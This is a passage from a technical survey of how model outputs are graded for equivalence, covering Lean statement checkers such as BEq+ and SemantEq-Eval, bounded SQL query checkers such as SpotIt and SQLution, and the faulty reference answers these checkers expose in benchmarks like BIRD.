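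The last two stages use the library, but only theorems of the form "A equals B" or "A if and only if B", which Li and colleagues call *bridges*. The checker collects the bridges that match some part of either statement and uses them to rewrite one statement into the other. For the group theorem, the bridge is the library's theorem that a number is even if and only if it leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. These stages come last because they are slow, and the faster stages before them already settle about three quarters of all directions.

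Some pairs need two bridges in a row. A problem from the 1996 USA Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that the average of 90 numbers has a certain value. The reference multiplies the sum of the numbers by 1/90, while the candidate divides each number by 90 before adding. One bridge turns "1/90 times the sum" into "the sum divided by 90", and a second moves the division inside the sum. SemantEq-Eval uses only one bridge at a time by default, so it misses this pair. When allowed two in a row, it accepts the pair without having to prove the olympiad problem.

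In October 2026 Li and colleagues also ran BEq+ on the 1,303 ProofNetVerif pairs from the first section. With the corrected labels, BEq+ had a precision of 95.8% and a recall of 61.8%, compared with 100% and 65.6% for SemantEq-Eval. SemantEq-Eval accepted 14 more of the 369 equivalent pairs and made no false acceptances, while BEq+ made ten. However, Li and colleagues know of one false acceptance by SemantEq-Eval elsewhere in ProofNetVerif.

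With the original labels, BEq+'s recall on these pairs was 48.8%, almost the same as Poiroux and colleagues had reported. Correcting the labels moved 102 pairs from "equivalent" to "not equivalent". BEq+ had accepted only two of them, so its recall rose by 13 points without any change to the program.

### What extra time buys

To measure the effect of extra time, Li and colleagues ran both checkers on the 369 equivalent pairs above and 38 from a separate collection, 407 in total. They then gave SemantEq-Eval progressively larger search limits. The table shows four of the twelve runs.

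| Checker | Mean time per pair | Longest time | Total CPU time | Pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 6.3 s | 74 s | 0.71 h | 245 (60.2%) |
| SemantEq-Eval, default | 30.5 s | 489 s | 3.45 h | 266 (65.4%) |
| SemantEq-Eval, two bridges in a row | 50.7 s | 606 s | 5.73 h | 269 (66.1%) |
| SemantEq-Eval, largest limits | 271.3 s | 3,126 s | 30.67 h | 269 (66.1%) |

The default SemantEq-Eval takes 2.7 hours longer than BEq+ and gains 21 pairs, or about eight minutes per additional pair. The next three pairs take about 46 minutes each, and another 25 hours after that add none. Going from the default to the largest limits increases CPU time 8.9-fold and adds at most three pairs out of 407.

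The median time for SemantEq-Eval is two seconds in every run, even though the mean rises ninefold. The checker accepts about two thirds of the pairs, most of them quickly, so the median pair is always a quick one. Raising the limits doesn't affect pairs for which the checker has already found a proof. The extra time goes to the remaining third, where the search runs to the higher limit and usually still fails.

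BEq+ has higher recall than SemantEq-Eval when the time limit is below about 15 seconds per pair; above that, SemantEq-Eval's is higher. Li and colleagues found this by calculating how many pairs each checker would accept if it had to stop after a given number of seconds. Someone who grades hundreds of thousands of outputs may well prefer BEq+ if a few false acceptances are tolerable.

These times may also understate how long it takes to grade real outputs, because all 407 pairs are equivalent. When an output is wrong, there is no proof for the checker to find, so it runs every stage unless an early test rules the pair out. A weak model could therefore take longer to grade than a strong one, because most of its outputs are wrong.

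A limit in seconds also means that the same pair might pass on a fast computer and fail on a slow one. SemantEq-Eval avoids this by limiting the number of rewrites and candidate bridges instead, so two runs always give the same verdict, however long they take. But the verdict still depends on the version of Lean and its library. On the same 407 pairs, BEq+ reached a recall of 61.4% with an older version of Lean and 60.2% with a newer one. The difference is about five pairs, which is more than SemantEq-Eval gained from 27 extra hours of computing.

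Extra time is more useful in the verification of neural networks, where a program tries to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in some range. Fast methods use a *relaxation*, which replaces the exact outputs of each unit with a simpler set that contains them. Suppose a tiny network computes max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), and we want to prove that the result stays below 1.5 for all x between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a simple relaxation gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the claim. *Branch and bound* splits the range at 0. On each half one of the terms is zero, so the sum is at most 1, which proves the claim. A network with n such units has at most 2^n combinations of active and inactive units, and a program can settle each one exactly, so splitting always leads to an answer eventually, although 2^n may be far too many cases to check. At the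 annual competition VNN-COMP, verifiers run under a time limit. In 2024 a correct verdict earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout earned nothing. The tool α,β-CROWN, which combines fast relaxations with branch and bound, won every year from 2021 to 2025.

### Why the search levels off

SemantEq-Eval has no such finite list of cases to work through. It is deliberately restricted to rearranging statements and rewriting them with theorems already in the library. It never constructs a new mathematical object or proves a new bridging theorem. A longer time limit only lets it try more steps of the same kinds, so it still cannot prove two statements equivalent if the proof needs another kind of step.

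Li and colleagues describe two sorts of missed pair. In the first, the proof has to construct an object before it can use the other statement. For example, the reference for a 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad problem uses functions defined only for positive real numbers. A variant uses functions defined for all real numbers and assumes that positive inputs give positive values. The variant does not apply directly to a function f defined only for positive numbers, so to derive the reference from it, we first have to extend f to a function F on all real numbers, for instance by setting F(x) = f(x) when x is positive and F(x) = 0 otherwise. Then we show that F meets the variant's conditions and carry the result back to f. Because F appears in neither statement, rearranging the statements cannot produce it. A language model did find such a proof, which Li and colleagues print in full.

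In the second kind of case, the proof needs a bridging lemma that the library lacks or has in only one direction. For example, a checker can replace one of the first section's two definitions of an average with the other only after someone has proved them equal. A search that relies on bridging lemmas already in the library cannot prove that equality itself.

The olympiad average seems to be a similar case. Besides the version that divides each number by 90, Li and colleagues tested one that a model had written without seeing the reference. This version also numbers the terms of the sum differently, and SemantEq-Eval did not settle it. A proof would have to map the old numbering to the new one, and that mapping may be the kind of object the search cannot supply.

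The plateau at 269 pairs does not by itself prove this explanation, because even the largest search is far from exhaustive. With those limits, SemantEq-Eval may try up to 320 bridges at each step and use up to eight in a row, which allows about 10^20 chains. It keeps at most 96 intermediate statements at each depth and drops the rest, so some of the missed pairs might have a chain of permitted steps that the search discarded early. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the plateau is a property of their particular search algorithm, and they do not count how many missed pairs need a new object or a new bridge.

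Changing the prover gives better evidence. Li and colleagues asked a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, to write the proofs, and accepted only those that passed an audit based on the same kinds of step. The audit allowed the model to construct objects and prove small lemmas, within certain rules. With the best of four prompts, the model's proofs covered 330 of the 407 pairs, including 75 that the default search had missed, but the model failed on 11 that the search had accepted. It took about two hours on the 407 pairs and 104 others, running on OpenAI's servers instead of a laptop. Some of the 75 may have needed only a chain that the search had discarded, but raising the search limits four- to eightfold had recovered at most three pairs.

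## Searching for a difference instead of a proof

When a Lean checker finds no proof, the output may still be right. For database queries, researchers often search instead for a database on which the output and the reference return different results.

Benchmarks for text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query, usually run the generated query and a reference query on one fixed database and compare the rows they return. *Bounded checking* instead checks whether the two queries agree on every database whose tables have at most K rows.

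### Treating the database as an unknown

Suppose a table R lists people by id and date of birth. Klopfenstein and colleagues use it to compare two queries:

- select id from R where id > 1
- select id from R where id > 2

With K = 1, the table has at most one row. The checker writes x for the id in that row and gives an SMT solver three constraints:

1. The first query returns x if x > 1, and otherwise nothing.
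2. The second query returns x if x > 2, and otherwise nothing.
3. The two results differ.

Both queries return nothing if x is 1 or less, and both return x if x is 3 or more. Only x = 2 meets all three constraints, so the solver returns "sat" with that value. The checker turns the value into a one-row table with id 2. A fixed test database reveals this difference only if it contains a row with that id.

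For larger K, the checker gives each table K rows of unknown values, plus a true-or-false variable for whether each row exists, so one formula also covers all the smaller tables. The checker works through each query one operation at a time. The formulas grow quickly because joining two tables of five rows produces 25 candidate rows.

The search also has to respect the rules of the database. The first section's pair of queries, with and without "distinct", are equivalent if the database forbids duplicates, and a solver that ignored this rule would return a table that the database could never contain. *VeriEQL* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds such rules to the formula as constraints. The paper tests its checker, also called VeriEQL, on 24,455 pairs of queries, over 95% of which came with rules of this kind. The checker proved or disproved equivalence within its bound for 77%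 of the pairs. An earlier bounded checker did so for under 2%, mainly because it did not support many of the features that real queries use.

### What each verdict guarantees

A counterexample is conclusive for any bound K, but an "unsat" verdict holds only within that bound. For example, a query for the ten youngest patients and a query for all patients, youngest first, agree on every table of up to ten rows but not on larger ones. A timeout or an unsupported feature leaves the result inconclusive.

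*Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) describes a *completeness threshold*, which would turn "unsat" into a full proof. It is a computable number B such that any two queries that differ do so on some database with at most B rows per table. Some simple languages have one. Queries that only filter the rows of one table treat each row separately, so if they agree on every one-row table, they agree on all tables. The rule about administrator accounts had a similar threshold of four accounts. But no program can compute a threshold for every pair of SQL queries, because searching up to it would decide equivalence, which is undecidable.

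*Few Rows Tell Them Apart* states that an exhausted search "proves nothing" without a threshold, yet people trust the search's verdicts. "Proves nothing" is a little too harsh, since the search does rule out every small counterexample. That is less useful the more often real queries differ only on large tables.

A counterexample can also be wrong if the solver models the database software inaccurately. In one of Klopfenstein and colleagues' cases, two queries looked up who wrote the most-viewed post, and the counterexample contained two posts with no view count. VeriEQL predicted that the queries would return different authors, but SQLite, the database program that the benchmark uses, returned the same author for both. Klopfenstein and colleagues therefore run every counterexample in SQLite and keep it only if the results differ. Depending on the system being graded, 93% to 96% of counterexamples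 passed this check.

### SpotIt on the BIRD benchmark

Klopfenstein and colleagues built SpotIt, a grader that extends VeriEQL to handle dates, strings and conversions between data types. They used it to regrade ten text-to-SQL systems on 1,533 questions from BIRD, a widely used benchmark with a human-written reference query for each question. SpotIt examined only the outputs that had passed BIRD's official test on a fixed database. It raised K from 1 to 5 one step at a time, with a 600-second limit on each solver call. Finding a counterexample took between 0.9 and 3.9 seconds on average, depending on the text-to-SQL system.

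Klopfenstein and colleagues also tried each counterexample database on the other systems' answers to the same question. The table shows accuracy, with rank in brackets, for the six systems that led the official ranking. The other four kept their places.

| System | Official test | SpotIt | SpotIt with shared counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-32B | 71.3% (1) | 58.8% (3) | 57.8% (4) |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% (2) | 59.8% (1) | 59.1% (1) |
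| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% (3) | 55.9% (6) | 55.0% (6) |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% (4) | 59.5% (2) | 59.0% (2) |
| CSC-7B | 69.2% (5) | 58.5% (4) | 58.0% (3) |
| RSL-SQL | 67.7% (6) | 56.6% (5) | 55.8% (5) |

SpotIt lowered the measured accuracy of all ten systems by 9.8 to 13.5 points, and by 10.2 to 14.3 points with shared counterexamples. CSC-32B had 207 fewer answers counted as correct and fell from first place to fourth. The official scores of six of the systems were less than four points apart, so a few dozen questions were enough to reorder them.

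When Klopfenstein and colleagues varied K from 1 to 7 for CSC-32B, SpotIt found many more differences at K = 2 than at K = 1, but few new ones past K = 3.

SpotIt also misses some differences within its bound. Sharing counterexamples caught about 15 more of CSC-32B's answers, and the databases that exposed them had at most five rows per table. SpotIt had already searched that range, or had tried to, so it must have missed these differences for reasons other than the bound, such as timeouts or unsupported features.

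SpotIt counts an answer as correct when the solver times out or cannot handle the query. Of the 1,094 CSC-32B answers that had passed the official test, SpotIt could translate 94.9% into constraints. It counted the other 56 as correct unless a shared counterexample showed that they differed from their references. If all 56 did differ, CSC-32B's score of 58.8% would be 3.7 points too high.

This matters much more on Spider 2.0, a benchmark with more complex queries. Klopfenstein and colleagues graded two models on 135 of its questions:

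| | OmniSQL | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the official test | 34.1% | 42.2% |
| Accuracy under SpotIt | 22.2% | 36.3% |
| Share of passing answers that SpotIt supports | 60.9% | 50.9% |

SpotIt accepted 49 of GPT-5's answers, but 28 of those used features it does not support, so more than half of the accepted answers had passed only the official test. Among the answers it could check, SpotIt found a difference in 16 of OmniSQL's 28 and 8 of GPT-5's 29. The answers it could not check may well contain differences too.

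### When the reference is wrong

SpotIt's counterexamples are small enough for a person to read, so Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 of the ones it found for CSC-32B. The model's query was wrong in 26% of these cases, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the reference query was wrong in most of the rest.

One of the faulty references answers a question about the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The table records a normal result as "-" or "+-". The reference keeps a row if the result "is not '-' or '+-'", but SQL treats the second part as a separate condition, and a bare "+-" counts as false, so the query also keeps patients whose result is "+-". All ten systems wrote queries that differ from this reference. On BIRD's own database, the reference and the model's query return the same date of birth, so the official test did not reveal the problem. Another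 question asks which country's gas station had the first customer of the day, but the reference sorts the latest customer first.

The ambiguous questions have more than one reasonable answer. For example, one asks how many male patients met several conditions, and one query counts each patient once while the other counts a patient once per examination. When the model was actually wrong, its query had usually left out a condition. For example, one question asks for the college of a student named Katy with a particular major, but the model's query filters only by name.

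Proving that an answer differs from the reference therefore does not prove that the answer is wrong. If the 50 cases are typical, only about 54 of CSC-32B's 207 lost answers were wrong, which accounts for 3.5 of the 13.5 points it lost. Because the sample is small, the true share of errors could be anywhere from about 16% to 40%. The other lost answers were mostly right, or at least defensible, and had matched a faulty reference on the test database by luck. A stronger search exposes such differences, so it can lower a correct system's score.

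Faulty references are most common where every system disagrees with the reference. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test but failed SpotIt. Klopfenstein and colleagues found faulty references in 31 of these, ambiguous questions in three, and real errors by the systems in only two. They also counted 294 questions on which CSC-32B and at least eight of the other nine systems failed the official test. Those references may be faulty too, though this is more speculative because systems also fail together on hard questions. If they are, even a perfect system could not score much above 80%.

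A separate audit supports the finding about BIRD. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026), experts reviewed 498 BIRD questions with the help of an AI agent and found errors in 263 (52.8%). They also found errors in 76 of 121 questions from a version of Spider 2.0. These counts include ambiguous questions and mistakes in the accompanying hints, as well as faulty queries. One hint equates "grades 1 through 12" with "K-12", which also includes kindergarten.

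Jin and Zhu then took 100 random BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that had errors, and reran 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Correcting the reference query alone turned 12 CHESS answers from wrong to right, and in 11 of these CHESS's original query already agreed with the corrected reference. Another system lost credit on two questions because it had made the same mistake as the annotators. The rankings before and after correction had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order.

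SpotIt, which compares answers with the uncorrected references, left CHESS in ninth place out of ten. Together, the two studies suggest that a stricter checker cannot make up for faulty references, although they used different sets of systems and 100 questions is a small sample. Jin and Zhu also added rows to the databases for six questions, so that certain wrong queries would no longer return the right result. Leaving those rows out hardly changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.95). But adding rows for six questions is a much weaker test than searching for a counterexample to every answer, so this result does not show that better testing is useless.

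### Counting copies of a row

VeriEQL creates new variables for the result of every operation in a query, and its formulas can become very large. For two queries that together had 29 syntax elements, such a formula had 2,916 elements at K = 1 and 18,001 at K = 3. Ding and colleagues describe a checker, SQLution, that avoids most of this by working out how many copies of a given row each query returns.

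In their example, the first query lists the hotels with fewer than four stars, followed by the hotels that cost less than 500, and keeps duplicates. The second lists only the hotels with fewer than four stars. Let h(t) be the number of copies of row t in the hotel table, and let a condition in square brackets equal 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The two queries return this many copies of t:

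f₁(t) = h(t) × [stars < 4] + h(t) × [price < 500]

f₂(t) = h(t) × [stars < 4]

The queries are equivalent exactly when f₁(t) = f₂(t) for every row and every table. Here the difference is h(t) × [price < 500], so a table with one five-star hotel priced at 100 is a counterexample. The first query returns the hotel once and the second does not return it. SQLution's formula for this pair has 26 elements, compared with 179 for the older method at K = 1.

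Queries that return only some columns are harder. To count how often an id appears in the result, the checker has to add up the copies of every possible row with that id, and there are infinitely many such rows. SQLution therefore limits the number of distinct rows in each table. With a limit of three, the sum has only three terms, but each row can still have any number of copies.

Ding and colleagues compared SQLution with VeriEQL and with Polygon, a newer tool that speeds up VeriEQL's method by searching a smaller space. One test set had 271 pairs that differ, each consisting of the reference answer to a question from the original Spider benchmark and a model's answer. For the other, a language model had altered 127 pairs from Spark SQL, a data-processing system, so that they differ. The table shows how many differences each tool found with a bound of up to 4, and the median time for the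 pairs that both Polygon and SQLution could handle.

| | VeriEQL | Polygon | SQLution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, 271 pairs | 81 | 140 | 269 |
| Spark SQL, 127 pairs | 55 | 84 | 110 |
| Median time, Spider | – | 47.4 ms | 8.0 ms |
| Median time, Spark SQL | – | 53.5 ms | 12.0 ms |

On a third test set, where each task asks for a database that separates 100 queries into groups, the median time fell from 13.4 seconds to 95 milliseconds. For grading single answers, the wider coverage matters much more than saving 40 milliseconds. Using VeriEQL, a grader that accepted every answer for which it found no counterexample would wrongly accept 190 of the 271 Spider answers, compared with 131 using Polygon and two using SQLution. Most of SQLution's advantage over Polygon comes from supporting more SQL features.

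SQLution found those last two differences at a bound of 10, although raising the bound just past 4 had revealed nothing new. So a search that seems to have levelled off, as SpotIt's did after K = 3, can still miss differences that appear only in larger tables.

The 17 Spark SQL pairs that SQLution missed use features it does not support, such as window functions, which compute values like a row's rank among other rows. Window functions also appear in 52.6% of the Spider 2.0 queries that SpotIt could not handle, so SQLution would not handle those queries either. SQLution also excludes queries that sort by a column with ties, so Ding and colleagues dropped 37 of the original 1,034 Spider pairs.

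### Provers for tables of any size

Counting copies can also help to prove that two queries are equivalent on databases of every size. *Proving Query Equivalence Using Linear Integer Arithmetic* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents SQLSolver, a sound prover that does this. It can show, for example, that counting the entries in each group gives the same result as counting them and then adding up the counts within each group. Earlier provers failed on this pair because one query has a single aggregate function and the other has two, so the queries' structures do not match.

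SQLSolver and SQLution both check whether any row can have f₁(t) ≠ f₂(t), but they treat the infinite sums differently. SQLSolver replaces them with a looser formula in ordinary integer arithmetic, which allows every real case and possibly some impossible ones. If this formula has no solution, the queries are equivalent on all databases. If it has a solution, it may be one of the impossible cases, so SQLSolver can neither conclude that the queries differ nor produce a counterexample. SQLution keeps the sums exact but considers only tables with few distinct rows. Its solutions are therefore real databases, but finding none doesn't rule out a difference on tables with more distinct rows.

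Ding and colleagues tested SQLSolver on equivalent pairs derived from the rewrite rules of two query optimizers, which replace a slow query with a faster equivalent one. It proved all 232 pairs from Apache Calcite and 114 of 127 from Spark SQL, a recall of 96.4%. The best of three earlier provers proved 99 and 56. Recall may be different for a model's answers, which can differ from the reference in ways that no optimizer would produce.

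Some provers do better than this on a restricted part of SQL. *SeQLean* (2026), which uses Lean to prove statements about SQL queries, describes the prover QED as unbounded and complete for a defined class of queries. To label the Spider pairs, Ding and colleagues ran sound provers and bounded checkers on every pair, accepted any proof or counterexample, and examined the remaining pairs by hand.

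## Which kind of equivalence counts as correct

A sound checker guarantees that every output it accepts has a certain relation to the reference, but someone has to choose that relation. Provable equivalence is the natural choice for Lean statements, but it accepts far too much. Yu and colleagues point out that "1 + 1 = 2" is now provably equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Both have proofs in Lean, so a prover can derive either from the other by ignoring the assumption and repeating the existing proof.

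No Lean checker could have accepted "1 + 1 = 2" as a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem before August 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. This became possible because provers can now prove more, not because either statement changed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes an 11-day run that produced 13 million lines of Lean. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

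The rule about administrator accounts does not have this problem. It holds for some collections of accounts and fails for others, so an equivalent formula has to agree with it in every case. A theorem about fixed numbers has only one case, in which it is true, so any other true theorem is equivalent to it. The references in ProofNetVerif come from textbook exercises, which mostly ask for a proof of something true. If a checker could find every proof that Lean's axioms allow, a model could answer "1 + 1 = 2" to every such exercise and be marked correct.

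### Five relations, from strict to loose

There are several stricter relations. Each pair in the table passes under the relation in its row but not under the one in the row above. For the last pair, the proof of this covers only a restricted form of SemantEq that uses no library theorems.

| Relation | A pair that it adds |
|---|---|
| Identical text | – |
| Definitional equality | 1 + 1 = 2, and 2 = 2 |
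| Structure-aware equivalence | x + y = z, and y + x = z |
| SemantEq | the account rule, and its contrapositive |
| Provable equivalence | "every natural number is at least 0", and the same with "and equals itself" added |

Definitional equality recognizes that 1 + 1 and 2 are the same number, but not that addition is commutative.

*Structure-aware equivalence* is Yu and colleagues' relation. It starts by writing each statement as a list of quantified variables, followed by premises and a conclusion. It then pairs the variables of the two statements one to one, keeping their types, their "for all" or "there is", and any dependence of one variable's type on another variable. Under a single pairing, one of two conditions must hold:

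- If both statements have premises, Lean can prove that the combined premises are equivalent and that the conclusions are equivalent. Neither proof may assume the premises.
- If neither statement has premises, the conclusions have the same connectives, and each comparison in one matches a comparison in the other. The two comparisons use the same relation with provably equal sides, or a mirrored relation (such as < and >) with the sides swapped.

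If only one of two statements has premises, they are not equivalent. "If x > 0 then x + y > 0" matches "if b > 0 then a + b > 0" when x is paired with b and y with a. Fermat's Last Theorem cannot match "1 + 1 = 2", because the theorem has four variables and the equation has none. For real numbers, even a < b and a + 1 < b + 1 do not match, since a and a + 1 are different numbers.

The condition for statements with premises has a gap because it still compares conclusions by provable equivalence. For natural numbers n, "if n > 0 then n < n + 1" and "if n > 0 then n ≤ n²" have identical premises, and both conclusions are true for every n, so Lean can prove the conclusions equivalent and the pair passes. This matters only when the conclusions hold without the premises, which is unusual for an exercise. Yu and colleagues mention that a finer version could also compare the structure inside premises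 and conclusions.

Li and colleagues define *SemantEq* by the steps that may turn one statement into another. There are four kinds:

1. Logical rearrangement replaces part of a statement with a logically equivalent part built from the same basic claims. Every basic claim has to affect the truth of both versions.
2. Bridge rewriting replaces one side of a library equation or "if and only if" theorem with the other. If the theorem has conditions, they must be provable at that point in the statement.
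3. A change of variables adds a new "for all" variable, or substitutes a particular expression for an existing one.
4. Structural weakening drops part of an "and", adds an alternative to an "or", replaces a named object with "there is", or adds a hypothesis. It may also remove a hypothesis that follows from the others by logic alone.

Two statements are SemantEq if a chain of such steps leads from each to the other. Both chains are necessary because a change of variables or a weakening can lose information. Each step preserves truth, so SemantEq implies provable equivalence.

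SemantEq allows logical rearrangements such as contraposition, so the account rule and its contrapositive are equivalent under SemantEq but not under structure-aware equivalence. SemantEq also allows a change of domain, so "P(n) for every natural number n" can become "P(z) for every integer z that is at least 0". Structure-aware equivalence does not allow this because the types differ.

Li and colleagues prove that SemantEq is stricter than provable equivalence only for chains that use no bridges. In their example, the last pair in the table, logic alone cannot supply the extra claim that every number equals itself, so no chain without bridges leads to the longer statement.

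Bridges weaken this protection considerably. For example, the definition counts n + 0 = n and n × 1 = n as equivalent, although they are facts about different operations. Rewriting n + 0 as n turns the first fact into n = n, and rewriting the left side as n × 1 gives the second. Both steps are reversible. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a bridge whose conditions the library can prove may connect any two provably equivalent statements. So in practice, much of SemantEq's strictness has to come from the programs that check the proofs.

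The order in the table is also approximate. Neither team proves that structure-aware equivalence implies SemantEq, and ACE, Yu and colleagues' checker for structure-aware equivalence, rejects some pairs of statements that are definitionally equal. In one of their examples, the first statement assumes that x is nilpotent and the second assumes that there is an n with xⁿ = 0. Lean's library defines "nilpotent" this way, but ACE rejects the pair because the second statement has an extra variable, n.

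### When a better prover makes a worse checker

BEq and BEq+ miss the equivalences described earlier because their proof search is limited. These limits also hide how loose provable equivalence is, because a weak prover often cannot prove two unrelated theorems separately. A stronger prover finds more of the equivalences that hold, including those between unrelated theorems. A more complete checker for provable equivalence can therefore be less accurate at judging whether an output is a faithful translation.

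BEq+ can wrongly accept unrelated statements as equivalent when both are easy to prove. Yu and colleagues assembled 50 pairs of unrelated statements that Lean can prove equivalent, such as "n × 1 = n for every natural number n" and "s = s for every string s". BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of the pairs, depending on its prover, and ACE accepted none.

Li and colleagues ran BEq+ on 100 non-equivalent pairs, and it accepted 54, including 44 of the 50 pairs they had constructed to provoke errors. The other 50 pairs came from ProofNetVerif and included all ten of BEq+'s known errors on the test pairs.

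One of the ten errors shows how this happens. The reference states that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space have disjoint open sets around them. The candidate states only that two closed sets with an empty intersection are disjoint, which is little more than a definition. To derive the reference, BEq+ first establishes that the sets are disjoint. Its script appears to use the candidate for this step, but Lean takes the fact from the reference's own assumptions. A library theorem then completes the proof, which does not contain the candidate.

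These tests show that BEq+ can fail, but not how often it fails on real outputs. To measure that, Yu and colleagues divided ProofNetVerif into three groups. They reviewed the pairs originally labelled equivalent, agreeing with 787 of the labels and disputing 340. They kept the original labels for the 2,236 inequivalent pairs. They then compared BEq+'s usual tactics with a version that also used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as a prover. The table gives the number of pairs accepted, calculated from their percentages where necessary.

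| Group | BEq+ | BEq+ with GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| 787 agreed equivalent | 478 | 542 |
| 340 disputed | 8 | 15 |
| 2,236 labelled inequivalent | 2 | 16 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that stronger search increased false acceptances without improving agreement with human intent. The second claim is too strong, because the language model also added 64 correct acceptances and raised recall from 61% to 69%. But the 85 acceptances it added were much less reliable than the original ones. If we count the disputed pairs as wrong, a quarter of the added acceptances were errors, compared with about 2% of the originals.

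The effect is larger for near misses. Li and colleagues asked GPT 5.6 Sol to prove both directions of 104 non-equivalent pairs. Nearly all of these pairs were labelled equivalent in ProofNetVerif before Li and colleagues reviewed them. The model proved both directions for 43 pairs when asked for the shortest proof by any valid route, and for 45 when given no instructions about style. A checker that accepted any proof that compiles would therefore have accepted about two in five of the pairs.

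A false statement is never equivalent to a true reference, so even a perfect prover would reject every false output. The risk is limited to outputs that are true but make a different claim from the reference, such as a special case or a related theorem.

One possible remedy is a stricter test for statements that are easy to prove. *AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used BEq+ to score a model's formalizations and found that it accepted "3 + 0 = 3" for the theorem that n + 0 = n for every n. The revised method first checks whether automation can prove either statement alone. If it can, the pair fails unless a library search proved each statement using the other. This rejects the special case, but also some correct rewordings of easy theorems. The problem would grow with stronger automation, since a prover that could solve every exercise would make almost every reference count as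 easy.

### Auditing how a proof uses the other statement

Li and colleagues' answer is to let any prover search for a proof, but to accept the proof only if its steps pass an audit. Their own search program, SemantEq-Eval, uses four audits:

- The relevance audit runs before the search. It looks for parts of the goal that the other statement does not assert, and refuses the direction if it can prove one of them without that statement.
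- Proof-term grading inspects every fact in the finished proof, including any that a tactic has hidden in a helper lemma.
- The explosion check refuses a proof that derives a contradiction from the assumptions and then concludes the goal from it.
- The replay repeats the successful step without the other statement, and refuses the proof if the step still works.

For example, the relevance audit rejects "√2 is irrational, and 2 + 2 = 4" as a version of "√2 is irrational" because it can prove the added sum separately.

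To find out how much the audits contribute, Li and colleagues ran SemantEq-Eval with and without them on the same 100 non-equivalent pairs. The table shows how many pairs each checker wrongly accepted.

| Kind of pair | BEq+ | SemantEq-Eval without audits | SemantEq-Eval with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ProofNetVerif (50) | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Extra claim added (18) | 18 | 17 | 0 |
| Neighbouring theorem (14) | 9 | 7 | 0 |
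| Unrelated true fact (14) | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Contradictory hypotheses (4) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 54 | 35 | 0 |

Removing only the relevance audit lets in 19 wrong pairs, 15 of them with an added claim. Removing only proof-term grading lets in eight, only the explosion check three, and only the replay two. Restricting the search alone is therefore not enough, at least on pairs like these. Li and colleagues based the constructed pairs on failures they already knew about, so the zeros show that the audits work as designed but don't give an error rate for new kinds of failure. In its one known false acceptance, SemantEq-Eval accepted a candidate that adds an unused ordering to a space, because Lean supplied a suitable ordering automatically.

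A separate program, SemantEq-ProofAudit, checks proofs written by someone else. It reads the *proof term*, the fully explicit proof that Lean's kernel checks, instead of the commands that produced it. The steps that lead to the goal may use only the other statement, rules of logic, and bridges that convert one form into another. The other statement must contribute to every part of the proof, such as each branch of a case split, and the proof may apply it only to objects that belong to the goal. Finally, the program removes the other statement and tests whether the rest of the proof still proves the goal.

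Some of the rejected proofs plainly make no use of the reference. In an exercise about groups, the reference states that the centre of a product is isomorphic to the product of the centres, while the candidate states that the two are equal as sets. The language model's proof introduces the reference but never uses it, and finishes by citing a library theorem that already states the candidate.

Other proofs are ingenious. One reference states that, in any partially ordered set, a lower bound x of a non-empty subset is at most an upper bound y. The candidate claims this only for linear orders, where any two elements are comparable. The model still derived the general statement from the special one by applying the candidate to truth values instead of elements. Truth values are linearly ordered if "false" lies below "true", and the candidate then implies that "x ≤ y" is true. The proof is valid,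 but the audit rejects it because the goal has nothing to do with ordering truth values.

SemantEq-ProofAudit certified none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs under any of the four prompts. With the best prompt, which asked the model to carry the assumed statement over into the goal, it certified 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs. With the prompt for the shortest proof, it certified 309, because the audit rejected more shortcuts. Of the 77 pairs missed with the best prompt, 57 had proofs that compiled in both directions. Rejecting irrelevant proofs therefore meant also rejecting about 15% of the equivalent pairs that the model had proved.

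The audit is also lenient in some ways, such as letting a library fact satisfy a condition of the other statement, because a change of domain often requires one. Disallowing library facts that do not depend on the goal's own assumptions lowers the count from 330 to 323, and disallowing all library facts used this way lowers it to 303, so the result does not depend much on this choice.

### Labels, libraries and faithful rewordings

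The zero out of 104 is weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues decided themselves which pairs were non-equivalent, and they reviewed 88 of the 104 because SemantEq-Eval had never accepted them and SemantEq-ProofAudit had certified them in at most one direction. If the audit had wrongly certified a pair in both directions, these criteria would not have selected it for review, and it would probably have stayed labelled equivalent. A person made every final decision, so the labels may well be right, but for those 88 pairs the zero follows from how the team selected them. The team also never ran SemantEq-ProofAudit on the pairs that ProofNetVerif itself labels inequivalent. Under the original labels, the audit's result is 330 of 511, a recall of 65%.

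Yu and colleagues' review gives some independent support for changing the labels, because they set their own without using any checker's verdicts. They disputed 30% of the pairs labelled equivalent in the whole collection, while Li and colleagues changed 22% of those in the part they examined. Both teams found that the original labels counted too many pairs as equivalent, though they used different standards for equivalence.

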